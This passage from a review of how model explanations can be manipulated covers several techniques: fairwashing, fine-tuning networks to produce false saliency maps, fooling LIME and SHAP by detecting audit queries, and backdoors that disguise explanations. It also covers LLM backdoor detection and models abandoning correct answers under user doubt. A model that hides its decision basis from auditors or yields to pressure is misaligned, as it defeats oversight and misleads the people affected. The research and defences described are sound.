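*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of how a bank could exploit this freedom without recoding anything. The bank's model scores loan applicants by $0.9\,x_{\text{gender}} + 0.1\,x_{\text{income}}$, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and then converts the score into a probability. The weights show severe discrimination. The bank then adds a third input, the tax each applicant paid, which is always 40% of income, so $0.4\,x_{\text{income}} - x_{\text{taxes}}$ is zero for every applicant. Adding 1,000 times this quantity to the score changes the weights without changing anyone's result.

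| Feature | Original weight | New weight | Original gradient × input | New gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Income | 0.1 | 400.1 | 0.1 | 400.1 |
| Taxes | not used | −1,000 | not used | −400 |

The last two columns are for a man with an income of 1 on the model's scale. Gender accounts for 0.9 of his total score of 1.0 under both models. In a bar chart of the new scores, the bars for the financial features would be much longer than the bar for gender.

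An auditor can expose the trick in this example because the two models agree only when taxes are exactly 40% of income. If the auditor submits data for a woman with an income of 1 and taxes of 0.39, her score rises by 10 and her probability of getting a loan goes from 31% to more than 99.9%.

Anders and colleagues prove a general result for gradients, gradient × input and a variant of LRP. They assume that the data vary in only $d$ independent directions out of the $D$ that the input format allows. Then, for any classifier and any target explanation, another classifier exists that gives the same output on all the data but has explanations close to the target. If no score exceeds 0.5 in absolute value, the mean squared error between its explanations and the target is at most $d/D$. If photographs with 3,072 pixel values varied in only 30 independent ways, the error would be at most about 0.01.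 This manipulation is possible because training fixes the model's behaviour only along the directions in which the data vary. The gradient also has components in all the other directions, and the model's owner can set those at will.

The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not that it is easy to find. For neural networks, the researchers used training to search for one, which preserves the outputs only approximately.

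Their remedy is to remove the part of the explanation that points away from the data. In the bank example, this means projecting the weights onto the plane where taxes are 40% of income. The result is (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) for both models, and gender again has the largest weight. But the auditor needs enough data to work out the directions in which it varies, and these are much harder to determine in photographs than a fixed tax rate.

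### Training a network to mislead

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, tested how much accuracy a model's owner would have to lose to falsify its saliency maps. They took three networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further to produce false maps while still classifying correctly. In one version, the map had to highlight the edge of the picture whatever the picture showed. The table gives the accuracy of each network's first guess and the share of 10,000 test photographs on which the manipulation succeeded.

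| Network | Method targeted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Maps misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% |
| VGG19 | LRP | 72.4% | 71.8% | 87.5% |
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% |
| ResNet50 | LRP | 76.1% | 73.0% | 83.2% |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% |
| DenseNet121 | LRP | 74.4% | 72.5% | 26.6% |

The success rates depend on thresholds the researchers chose. Models with similar accuracy can also make different predictions. The two ResNet50 models in the fourth row must disagree on at least 3.1% of the photographs and could disagree on many more.

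Another version was meant to swap the explanations for "African elephant" and "firetruck" in composite pictures that contained both. With LRP as the target, it worked on about 95% of the test pictures for VGG19, about a third for ResNet50 and none for DenseNet121. Training a model to distort one method's explanations sometimes distorted those of other methods too. When the researchers trained VGG19 to move the centre of its LRP maps, half of its Grad-CAM maps moved as well, but when they trained it to highlight the edge of the picture in LRP maps, its Grad-CAM maps were almost unaffected.

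After this much retraining, the network might be using different parts of the picture, in which case the new maps would be correct. Heo and colleagues tested this on one of their manipulated DenseNet121 models by altering pixels in order of importance and recording how quickly the prediction deteriorated. When the order came from the original map, the predictions of the original and manipulated networks deteriorated almost identically, so both networks seemed to depend on the same pixels. Altering pixels in the order given by the manipulated map did less damage than altering them at random. This is good evidence that the new map was false, although the test relies on damaged pictures that neither network would be given in normal use.

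The manipulation would be hard to detect from the network's behaviour alone. Adding small random noise to the weights affected the accuracy of the original and manipulated networks in much the same way, and the false maps persisted. SmoothGrad offered some protection, since producing convincing false maps for it lowered top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the first five guesses) by about 10 percentage points.

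In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) combined a text classifier with a small second network that hardly affects the output but has very large gradients for words the model's owner chooses. This is possible because a function can be nearly flat overall and still have steep gradients. For example, adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x)$ to a model $f(x) = x$ changes the output by at most 0.001, but the gradient, which was 1 everywhere, now ranges from −9 to 11.

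The combined model made the same prediction as the original on 99% of texts in a sentiment task and 98% in a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows how often each method ranked a text's first word as the most important in the sentiment task.

| Method | Original model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 8.3% | 99.5% |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% |

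Integrated gradients largely resisted the manipulation because it accumulates gradients along a path, so steep rises and falls cancel out. In the one-feature example, its score for a path from 0 to 1 would change by no more than 0.001. But when the researchers also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, integrated gradients ranked the opening word first in 47.8% of the sentiment texts, though in only 5.6% of cases in the sentence task.

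Wang and colleagues also concealed a gender bias. They trained a classifier to distinguish surgeons' biographies from physicians', using data in which female surgeons and male physicians were deliberately rare. The gradient gave gender pronouns 15% more weight than the average word in the original model, but 56% less in the combined model. Integrated gradients still gave the pronouns above-average weight. They took the second network from the sentiment task, so an owner could reuse one such network for several models.

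An intervention test can reveal that the highlighted words don't matter to the prediction. Replacing the one word that had the largest gradient changed the original classifier's label for 31.7% of the sentiment texts. For the combined model, changing the label for a similar share of texts took two replacements, because the first usually went to the opening word and had no effect. Wang and colleagues recommend using several analysis methods that differ as much as possible. They expect LIME and SHAP to be immune to misleading gradients because neither uses gradients, but those methods have their own weakness.

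### Models that behave well when tested

LIME and SHAP query a model on artificial records, many of which are unlike real data. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model's owner can exploit this by using software to detect the artificial records. The model can then discriminate against real people while giving innocuous answers for the artificial records, and LIME and SHAP describe the innocuous behaviour.

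The researchers used three datasets. For COMPAS, which contains the records of 6,172 defendants from a Florida county, they started with a classifier that predicted a high risk of reoffending for African Americans and a low risk for everyone else. The sensitive feature was gender in German Credit and the white share of a community's population in Communities and Crime. The concealed versions of the classifiers used a harmless feature to classify artificial queries.

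The table shows how often the sensitive feature no longer ranked first in the explanations of test records, and how often the concealed model agreed with the original biased model on real records.

| Dataset | LIME, lost first place | LIME, agreement | SHAP, lost first place | SHAP, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
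| German Credit | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

The concealment worked almost perfectly against LIME. For one defendant, LIME's score for race went from −0.42 to 0, while the score for the harmless feature went from 0 to 0.42. The explanations were also stable, since LIME ranked the same harmless feature as the most important for every COMPAS test record, even though race had determined every prediction.

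SHAP was harder to deceive. The agreement figures show that hiding the bias changed up to a quarter of the decisions about real records. When the innocuous answers depended on two harmless features instead of one, race dropped from first place in only 67% of the COMPAS explanations. SHAP's scores have to add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread them over several features. Even at the 84% success rate, race would still rank first in nearly 100 of 600 explanations, so the owner would not be safe from an auditor who looks at many cases. But a defendant who receives a single explanation would probably see nothing suspicious.

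The scheme depends on telling artificial records from real ones. When Slack and colleagues made this detection less accurate, both LIME and SHAP again ranked race first. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1. LIME kept ranking race first until the score reached about 0.8, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but hiding race from it completely required very accurate detection.

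### Defences against concealed bias

An obvious defence is to make the queries look like real data, which Sarpong and Commey also recommend. An early attempt, *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020), used a neural network to generate realistic records and detected biased behaviour more accurately than ordinary LIME. In *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) explain that a good generator learns which features go together, such as the size and price of a house.

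The researchers tested three generators and assumed that the owner could use the same ones to prepare the deception. Two of them made LIME considerably more robust on COMPAS and German Credit, but not on Communities and Crime. Many features in that dataset are percentages that have to add up to 100, and the researchers believe the generators missed this constraint. The third generator made LIME less robust. IME, a sampling-based method for Shapley values, was fairly robust even without a generator.

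Better queries can also change the explanations of models that were not built to deceive. For these models, the modified LIME gave considerably different scores from the original, while the changes to SHAP and IME were negligible. The generators that produce the queries also need data like those used in training, so Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja argue that inspectors should have a legal right to the training data.

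Realistic queries also can't show which of two features a model uses if the two always vary together. In the bank example, if taxes are always 40% of income, no realistic query can vary one without the other. Unrealistic queries could separate them, but an owner can detect such queries.

Another defence combines explanation methods. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (*SHLIME*, 2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and obtained nearly identical results. They then multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, hoping to get both LIME's resistance to inaccurate detection and SHAP's more gradual decline. The combined score identified race reliably until the F1 score reached about 0.75, then deteriorated gradually.

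However, Chauhan and colleagues tested the combination only against models built to deceive LIME or SHAP separately, and they acknowledge that a fair comparison needs an adversary designed for the combination. Slack and colleagues had found that models built to deceive LIME don't deceive SHAP, so a combination has an advantage until the model's owner adapts. Multiplication also has a weakness, because if LIME gives race a score of 0, as it did for the defendant above, the product is 0 whatever SHAP finds.

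A third approach tries to detect the deception. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) compares the model's prediction for each query with its predictions for the most similar real records, which the auditor has collected independently. If the model classifies real defendants by race and artificial ones by another feature, its predictions for many queries will differ from those for similar real defendants. The auditor computes a score from these differences and flags the model if the score exceeds a threshold.

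With a suitable threshold, the method separated five deceptive models from three honest ones without error. Any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 worked for SHAP, but LIME required one between 0.11 and 0.12, because an honest COMPAS model scored 0.11 and a deceptive Communities and Crime model scored 0.12. LIME's queries are so unlike real records that even an honest model's answers to them look odd. An auditor has to choose the threshold before knowing which models are deceptive, so the margin for LIME is too narrow to rely on.

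Carmichael and Scheirer also discarded the suspicious queries and computed the explanations from the rest. They measured how well each explanation's ranking of features matched the features the model used. On COMPAS, the correlation for LIME was 0.31 with an undisguised model, 0.10 when the model used two harmless features as a disguise, and 0.31 again after they removed the suspicious queries. The defence therefore restored LIME's usual performance, which was low to begin with.

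### Hidden triggers

A model can also be trained to behave normally unless the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture. This hidden response to the trigger is called a backdoor. Investigators sometimes look for backdoors with saliency maps, which may highlight the trigger. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) showed that a backdoor can control the explanation as well as the prediction.

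"Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors" distinguishes three attacks in which a trigger in the input activates a backdoor in the model. In the simplest, the trigger changes only the explanation. In a red-herring attack, it also changes the prediction, and the explanation highlights something irrelevant, which misleads the investigator. In a full disguise, the trigger changes the prediction but leaves the explanation as it was. All three attacks worked against gradient maps, class activation maps such as Grad-CAM, and LRP-style methods.

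Full disguise shows that an explanation can be stable without being faithful. The trigger changes the model's decision, so a faithful explanation should change too, but the attacker has trained the model to keep the explanation stable. Which attack is more useful depends on the task. Noppel and colleagues point out that a detector of malicious phone apps would arouse suspicion if it labelled an app harmless but highlighted malicious features. For this task, they used a red herring that highlighted harmless features instead.

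The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a backdoored network by Viering and co-authors that normally produces false Grad-CAM maps but produces the original ones when the trigger is present. An owner could then consult the real maps in private while everyone else sees the false ones.

Work on defences is more recent. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) proposes a defence that uses batch normalisation, which rescales the values passed between a network's layers. For language models, *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) uses the model's explanations to help detect backdoors. If a trigger forces a classifier to label a complaint "positive", the reasons the classifier gives may no longer fit the label or the text. An attacker can manipulate these reasons too, so the paper adds two checks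 that do not assume they are faithful. The first tests whether the passages quoted as evidence support the label on their own, and the second tests whether the prediction stays the same across different parts of the text.

### Explanations from an interested party

A model's owner can also supply a misleading explanation without changing the model. One way, known as fairwashing, is to publish a simple set of rules that looks fair and reproduces most of the model's decisions. Suppose a lender's rules match its model on 950 of 1,000 applications, a fidelity of 95%. Even at that high fidelity, the other 50 applications could all come from women whom the model rejected because of their gender and whom the rules would have accepted.

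*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) found that such rules keep a high fidelity for people outside the group the owner made them for. A company that prepared an explanation for one group of complainants could therefore reuse it for the next group, or even for a different model. The paper suggests that low fidelity for particular subgroups might reveal the practice. In the lender's case, an auditor could find the problem by checking the 50 disagreements separately, but would need to know the model's decisions and the applicants' gender.

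*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), an overview, reports that theorists have proved fairwashing remains possible even when all of a model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations instead of inspecting the model. The 2023 survey reports that users who query a company for explanations would need impractically many queries to detect manipulation.

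An explanation that an interested party supplies, or that someone else computes on that party's model, is therefore not proof of how the model decides. Repeating the computation doesn't help, since a manipulated model can give the same false explanation every time. These experiments show that owners can manipulate explanations, but none measures how often they do. Explanations can still be useful to auditors. If LIME ranks race first for many defendants, that is a good reason to investigate, because an owner trying to hide the model's use of race would have tried to keep it from ranking first.

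The interested party may also be one of many contributors to a model. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each participant sends a central server a short summary of which groups of features matter, and the server combines the summaries into a shared reference. A dishonest participant can submit a false summary without reducing the model's accuracy. The paper calls this attribution poisoning.

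The server therefore combines the summaries with a median or a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values. If four hospitals report importances of 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33 for a feature and a fifth falsely reports 0.95, the mean is 0.44 but the median is 0.32. This protection fails if most participants collude. Also, a hospital that reports honestly but whose patients really are different would have little influence on the shared explanation.

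## Experiments that reword the prompt of a language model

Rewording a question may be enough to change a language model's explanation, even without access to the model's parameters. Suppose a model has refused a loan application. One bank employee asks it "Why did you refuse this application?" and another asks "What made you turn this application down?" The questions mean the same thing, so the two self-explanations should give the same reasons.

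Many of the experiments that researchers cite on this point change more than the wording, and then a different explanation may be appropriate.

| Change | Example | Should the reasons stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "What made you turn this application down?" | Yes, if the answer does |
| Prompting strategy | "Work through the file step by step before you answer" | Not necessarily, because the model may reach its answer differently |
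| Framing | A note that the bank has tightened its standards | Not necessarily, because the prompt contains new information |
| User pressure | "I doubt that. Are you sure?" | Not if the answer changes |
| Edited material | An extra payment in the applicant's file | Only if the edit is irrelevant to the decision |

### A design for paraphrase tests

A sound test of paraphrases has five steps:

1. Write several paraphrases of each prompt.
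2. Check that every paraphrase keeps the meaning.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model gives the same answer to every wording.
4. Run each wording many times to measure the noise floor.
5. Compare the reasons between wordings, and between runs of the same wording.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example of the first two steps. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini write the paraphrases and discarded any that shared at least 80% of their words with the original. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether each paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a separate model to check that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. Human reviewers of about 1,250 pairs judged the questions equivalent in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

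Even a low error rate matters when each question has several paraphrases. If 5% of paraphrases change the meaning, about 23% of sets of five will contain at least one that does. Using different models for writing, checking and answering also helps. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) used Gemini Flash both to reword explanations and to score the results, and warns that the model's biases may have made the scores look more stable than they were.

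The third step is necessary because rewording often changes the answer. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, with random sampling turned off. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points, but for some models and datasets up to 47% of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. An experimenter who compared explanations across all these sets would count many explanations that changed because the answer did.

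Experiments that compare explanations only when the answer stays the same tend to keep the easier questions. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to six models in seven languages. They compared a model's reasoning in two languages only where both answers were correct. Depending on the model, 268 to 362 of 500 science problems passed this and related checks. The reasoning diverged more on harder problems, so the results probably understate the divergence across all 500.

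Turning off random sampling doesn't replace the fourth step, for the same reason that fixing the random seed doesn't remove the noise floor for SHAP.

### Comparing explanations in free text

The fifth step requires a measure of whether two pieces of prose give the same reason. One approach extracts the factors each explanation names and computes their overlap. Another turns each text into a list of numbers and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. The simplest kind of list contains word counts. Another kind, an embedding, comes from a neural network trained to give similar texts similar lists. A third approach uses an entailment model, which estimates whether one statement implies another.

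The table shows simple versions of all three applied to an invented explanation, "The income is too low", with salary and income treated as the same thing.

| Second explanation | Relation to the first | Same factor name? | Word-count cosine | Does each imply the other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The salary is too low" | Same reason | No | 0.80 | Yes |
| "The income is not too low" | Contradiction | Yes | 0.91 | No |
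| "The debts are too high" | Different reason | No | 0.40 | No |

Factor overlap counts the synonym as a change and misses the contradiction, because it ignores whether the factor counts for or against the applicant. A prompt that supplies fixed feature names, such as one tested in the bank study *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), avoids the synonym problem. The word-count measure gives its highest score to the contradiction, since the two sentences differ only by the word "not". Embeddings handle synonyms better but can also place contradictory claims close together, as Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*.

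Shukla and colleagues therefore propose splitting each explanation into claims and measuring the distance between two claims $c$ and $c'$ by

$$d(c, c') = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p(c \Rightarrow c') + p(c' \Rightarrow c)\big]$$

where $p(c \Rightarrow c')$ is the estimated probability that $c$ implies $c'$. "The applicant earns 15,000 a year" implies "The applicant earns less than 20,000 a year", but not the reverse, so their distance is about 0.5. A contradiction and an unrelated reason both have a distance near 1, so an experimenter who wants to tell them apart has to test for contradiction separately. The proposal also matches the claims in order. This suits the mathematical derivations it is meant for, but it would penalise an explanation that lists the same reasons in a different order. Shukla and colleagues have not yet reported results.

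Sun and colleagues measured how much it matters whether responses are compared as whole texts or step by step. They embedded each whole response, and separately matched every reasoning step with its closest counterparts in the other response. Average similarity was 0.770 to 0.857 for whole texts and 0.502 to 0.629 for steps. The two measures use different embedding models and scales, so the gap between these averages proves little, and Sun and colleagues rely on rankings instead. Among the quarter of examples with the highest whole-text similarity, 52.1% to 67.3% were outside the top quarter for step similarity. This figure would be 75% if the measures were unrelated, so one is a poor substitute for the other. In two language pairs, bilingual annotators' judgments of whether the reasoning was equivalent agreed with the step measure.

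In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models that gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions still gave similar reasoning. The similarity was 0.784, which is 96% of the similarity between explanations of matching answers. The reasoning may have stayed the same until the final step, as the paper concludes, or the similarity measure may have missed the sentence that mattered. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning became significantly less similar when its answer changed.

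### An invented example of the noise floor

Suppose a model refuses the same loan application in every run. An experimenter runs three wordings of the prompt ten times each and records the main reason the model gives each time. All the numbers are invented.

| Wording | Income is the main reason | Debt is the main reason | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | 46.7% |
| B | 6 | 4 | 53.3% |
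| C | 2 | 8 | 35.6% |

For wording A, the reasons differ in 21 of the 45 possible pairs of runs, or 46.7%. The average for the three wordings is 45.2%, which is the noise floor.

The experimenter then compares runs from different wordings. The main reason differs in 46% of pairs between A and B, 62% between A and C, and 56% between B and C, for an average of 54.7%. Rerunning the same prompt changes the main reason 45.2% of the time, so rewording adds only 9.5 percentage points. Someone who tried each wording only once would miss this baseline and might report that paraphrasing changes the main reason more than half the time.

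The average also hides a difference between the paraphrases. A and B disagree no more often than repeated runs of either one, so there is no sign that the choice between them matters. C seems to shift the explanation towards debt, but if A and C had the same underlying rates, a gap this large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time. Ten runs per wording are too few to tell whether the shift is real.

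### Results for paraphrases

Few of the studies below compare explanations across true paraphrases. Sun and colleagues did so as a control for their work on languages, paraphrasing each question in English and analysing the responses in the same way. For every combination of model and dataset they tested, two English explanations agreed more closely than an English explanation and its counterparts in other languages. Within English too, whole-text similarity did not reliably predict step similarity.

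*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that rewording the prompt had almost no effect on answers. Five recent models judged ten moral scenarios, each worded two ways, with and without extended reasoning. Every model gave the same verdict to both wordings in at least nine scenarios. With only ten pairs, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. The comparison covers only yes-or-no verdicts, so a model could have justified the same verdict differently each time.

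The medical study *MEDEQUALQA* (2025) changed only the patient's pronouns. The models' reasoning was mostly similar across versions, but it differed much more in a minority of cases. In some of these, the model attributed the diagnosis to a different symptom. In others, it added or dropped diagnostic steps, or merely changed its tone. A pronoun can carry medically relevant information, so changing it is not strictly a paraphrase.

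### Changing the prompting strategy

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a model decides whether two records describe the same thing, such as a camera listed in two shops' catalogues. The model also has to score the importance of each attribute, such as the title or price, and give a counterfactual explanation.

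They used three prompts: a zero-shot prompt that contained only instructions, an example-based prompt that added ten solved cases with explanations, and a step-by-step prompt that included a request for intermediate reasoning. They compared the attribute rankings from different prompts using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of attribute pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The table shows averages over ten datasets.

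| Model | Zero-shot and step-by-step | Zero-shot and example-based | Step-by-step and example-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.63 means that about 82% of attribute pairs kept their order, and 0.31 means that about 66% did. Chance would give 50%. Agreement was lowest on an artificial dataset with 105 attributes per record, where no correlation exceeded 0.24.

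The study lacks two of the controls in the design above. It compares explanations for all record pairs, including those for which the prompts gave different answers. The researchers turned off random sampling and repeated every experiment five times, and their results varied by less than 5%. But those results are averages over many records, which can stay the same even if individual explanations change from run to run.

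The counterfactual explanations looked more alike, with average cosine similarities between 0.56 and 0.76. This may be partly because a counterfactual repeats the original records with only a few values changed, so two counterfactuals that change different attributes would still share most of their text.

Teofili and colleagues also tested faithfulness by removing the highest-ranked attributes and recording how quickly the model's matching accuracy fell. Lower scores are better on their scale. Averaged over the three prompts, Llama's attribute rankings scored 0.27, while ChatGPT-5's and Claude's both scored 0.21. ChatGPT-5's rankings agreed far more across prompts than Claude's, so the more stable rankings were not more faithful in this comparison of two models. The test has weaknesses, because records with missing attributes may be off-distribution and the models started from different levels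 of accuracy.

A prompt can also make an explanation more plausible and less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested a prompt that told models to identify the words that served as evidence before editing them. The resulting counterfactuals needed smaller edits and matched human judgements of the evidence better, but they were less faithful to the models' behaviour.

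### Framing the situation

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, studied models' reports of their own state. These reports are related to self-explanations but don't give reasons for an answer. Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new error message. With each action, they rated their "aversiveness" from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Szeider treats the ratings only as output and doesn't assume that the models feel anything.

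In one condition, the models could also use a tool that supposedly cleared "accumulated state" and restored a neutral baseline. Using it left the task impossible. In the control condition, they had a tool for checking the system's status. Further conditions separated the effect of the tool's description, which the model read beforehand, from that of the message the tool returned after use. The table gives the average change in the rating between a use of the tool and the next action.

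| Model | Relief in description and reply | Relief in description only | Relief in reply only | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.49 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | −1.14 | −0.90 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −1.65 | −1.61 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −1.59 | −0.63 | −0.57 |

Across the four models, ratings fell by 1.17 points after the full relief tool and by 1.29 when only the description promised relief. The conditions weren't perfectly separated, because even the neutral reply said that the state "has been reset", and the neutral description offered "a fresh start".

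The models chose when to use the tools, and the relief tool's description recommended it for moments of strain. Unusually high ratings tend to be followed by lower ones anyway, which could account for part of the drop. Szeider's comparison with the status tool doesn't fully remove this problem, because models had less reason to use that tool when their ratings were at a peak. Comparing the early and late parts of whole sessions avoids it. Grok's average rating rose by 2.78 points between the two parts with the status tool and by 1.26 with the relief tool. The other three models' ratings also rose less with the relief tool, though the difference was slight for Gemini.

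Szeider then told the models to ignore the tool's language and base their ratings on task outcomes alone. Gemini and Grok still gave lower ratings after using the tool. Claude never used it under this instruction, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison. The models also described their state in words, and the share of positive labels rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

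The ratings may have fallen because the reports were unfaithful and merely fitted the story in the tool's description. Szeider also considers that the description may have changed the model's internal processing, as a placebo can change how much pain a patient feels, and that the reports reflected this accurately. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. Either way, the ratings were a poor guide to progress on the task. They provide little evidence about paraphrases, because a promise of relief and a status check don't mean the same thing.

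### Challenging the answer

*A Pilot Study on Doubt Robustness of LLMs in Clinical Prediction Explanation* used hospital records from the MIMIC-III database. Models had to explain predictions of whether a patient would die in hospital and say whether they agreed with the predictions. The researchers then expressed doubt. Models trained mainly to follow instructions often reversed their position. Models with stronger reasoning did so less often, but their stability was still limited.

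These reversals are evidence of unstable answers. To assess the stability of explanations, a researcher would have to look separately at the cases where the answer stayed the same and check whether the stated reasons did too.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) separates the effect of user pressure from the effect of its wording. The study applied five kinds of pressure, such as claims of authority, to models that interpret both images and text, and worded each kind in four ways. It used only questions that the models had answered correctly without pressure. How often the models changed their correct answers varied 2.1 times as much between kinds of pressure as between wordings of the same kind. A study that used only one wording for each kind could still easily have confused the two effects.

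### Adding noise to the material

In *RobustExplain* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept the request the same and changed the data the model was asked about. The model received an invented customer's shopping history and a recommended product, and had to explain why the product suited the customer. The researchers added random purchases, shuffled the order, inserted or substituted items from other categories, or deleted details, each at five levels of severity. They tested four models on 20 customers, which gave 2,000 pairs of explanations.

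The overall similarity score combined word counts, keywords, phrasing and length. It was 0.532 for the largest model (70 billion parameters) and 0.492 for the two smallest (7 and 8 billion). The researchers describe this as moderate robustness.

The study does not compare repeated explanations of the same unaltered history, so it is hard to say how much of the dissimilarity the noise caused. The average score was 0.533 at the mildest level and 0.524 at the most severe. If noise were the main cause, the score should have fallen further as the noise increased. The researchers suggest that the models focus on customers' broad preferences, but the same pattern would appear if ordinary variation between runs caused most of the difference.

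Some of the changes in the explanations were appropriate because they reflected the new input. When the researchers added sports items to the history of a customer who mostly bought beauty products, the explanation for a skincare product began to mention an active lifestyle. The models were also explaining a recommendation supplied to them, so the scores don't measure whether a model's explanations of its own decisions are stable.

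### Searching for contradictions

An early experiment in *Make Up Your Mind!* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) looked for contradictory explanations instead of measuring average similarity. It used a model that judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The model wrote an explanation, and a separate network chose the label from that explanation alone.

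The researchers produced statements that contradicted each explanation, for instance by removing the word "not". A network trained to work backwards then generated a new second sentence that might lead the model to write one of those statements. The search succeeded if the model wrote one.

Given a first sentence about a man snowboarding in midair, the model explained its answer for "A guy is outside in the snow" with "Snowboarding is done outside", and its answer for "The guy is outside" with "Snowboarding is not done outside". Starting from 9,824 test cases, the search found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. Manual checks suggested that 82% involved realistic sentences, which leaves about 443 pairs and a success rate of 4.51%. Camburu and colleagues also looked for contradictions by hand in three experiments and found none.

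The new sentences didn't have to be paraphrases, and the labels could change. A contradiction also doesn't prove that either explanation is unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues describe a model that recognises a dog in a picture when someone asks about animals, but misses it when someone asks about huskies. Its explanations, "there is a dog" and "there is no dog", would contradict each other, but both could accurately report what the model detected. The contradiction would then reveal an error in the decision.

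*KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) made the search faster by using a database of everyday facts to find opposites and unrelated nouns. On the same kind of task, with a newer model, the original method took ten days and found contradictions for 2.19% of test cases, while the new method took 40 minutes and found them for 12.88%. One of the pairs was close to a true paraphrase. When the sentence was "A man is on a motorbike", the model explained that a dirt bike is a motorbike. When it was "The man is riding a motorbike", the model gave a different label and explained that a dirt bike is not a motorbike.

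The database contained mistakes, such as treating "people" as an opposite of "person", so the researchers removed some false contradictions by hand. They also found that more convincing explanations weren't necessarily more consistent. On a question-answering task, human judges preferred one model's explanations to another's, but the search found contradictions for 0.95% of the preferred model's cases and 0.42% of the other's.

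Adding relevant facts from the database to the input reduced the newer model's success rate only from 12.88% to 11.45%. Across all the models tested, the added facts prevented 58% of the earlier contradictions, but about a fifth of the contradictions found with the facts included were new.

### Training for consistency

More recent work changes the model's training. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (2024) gives the example of a model that says sparrows can fly because all birds can, then denies that penguins can fly. Chen, Singh and colleagues generated related questions with answers that fitted the original explanation and trained Llama 2 13B on them. They measured how often the model's later answers matched what a reader would expect from its explanation, using another language model in place of the reader.

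On seven datasets not used in training, this share rose from 76.1% to 79.4% for related questions and from 73.7% to 77.1% for paraphrases of the original question. About half of the average gain for paraphrases came from PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, where the share rose by 11.7 percentage points. The share hardly changed on two datasets, and it fell from 73.9% to 72.3% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

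This measure compares an explanation with later answers, so it doesn't show whether the explanations given for two paraphrases agree. The score can also rise without any change in the explanation. In one of the paper's examples, the explanation stayed the same after training, but the model's answers to related questions changed to fit it.

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ask a model to describe its behaviour in one prompt and observe the behaviour in another. They then train the model with a reward for agreement between the two. They treat changing the description and changing the behaviour as separate ways to achieve consistency.

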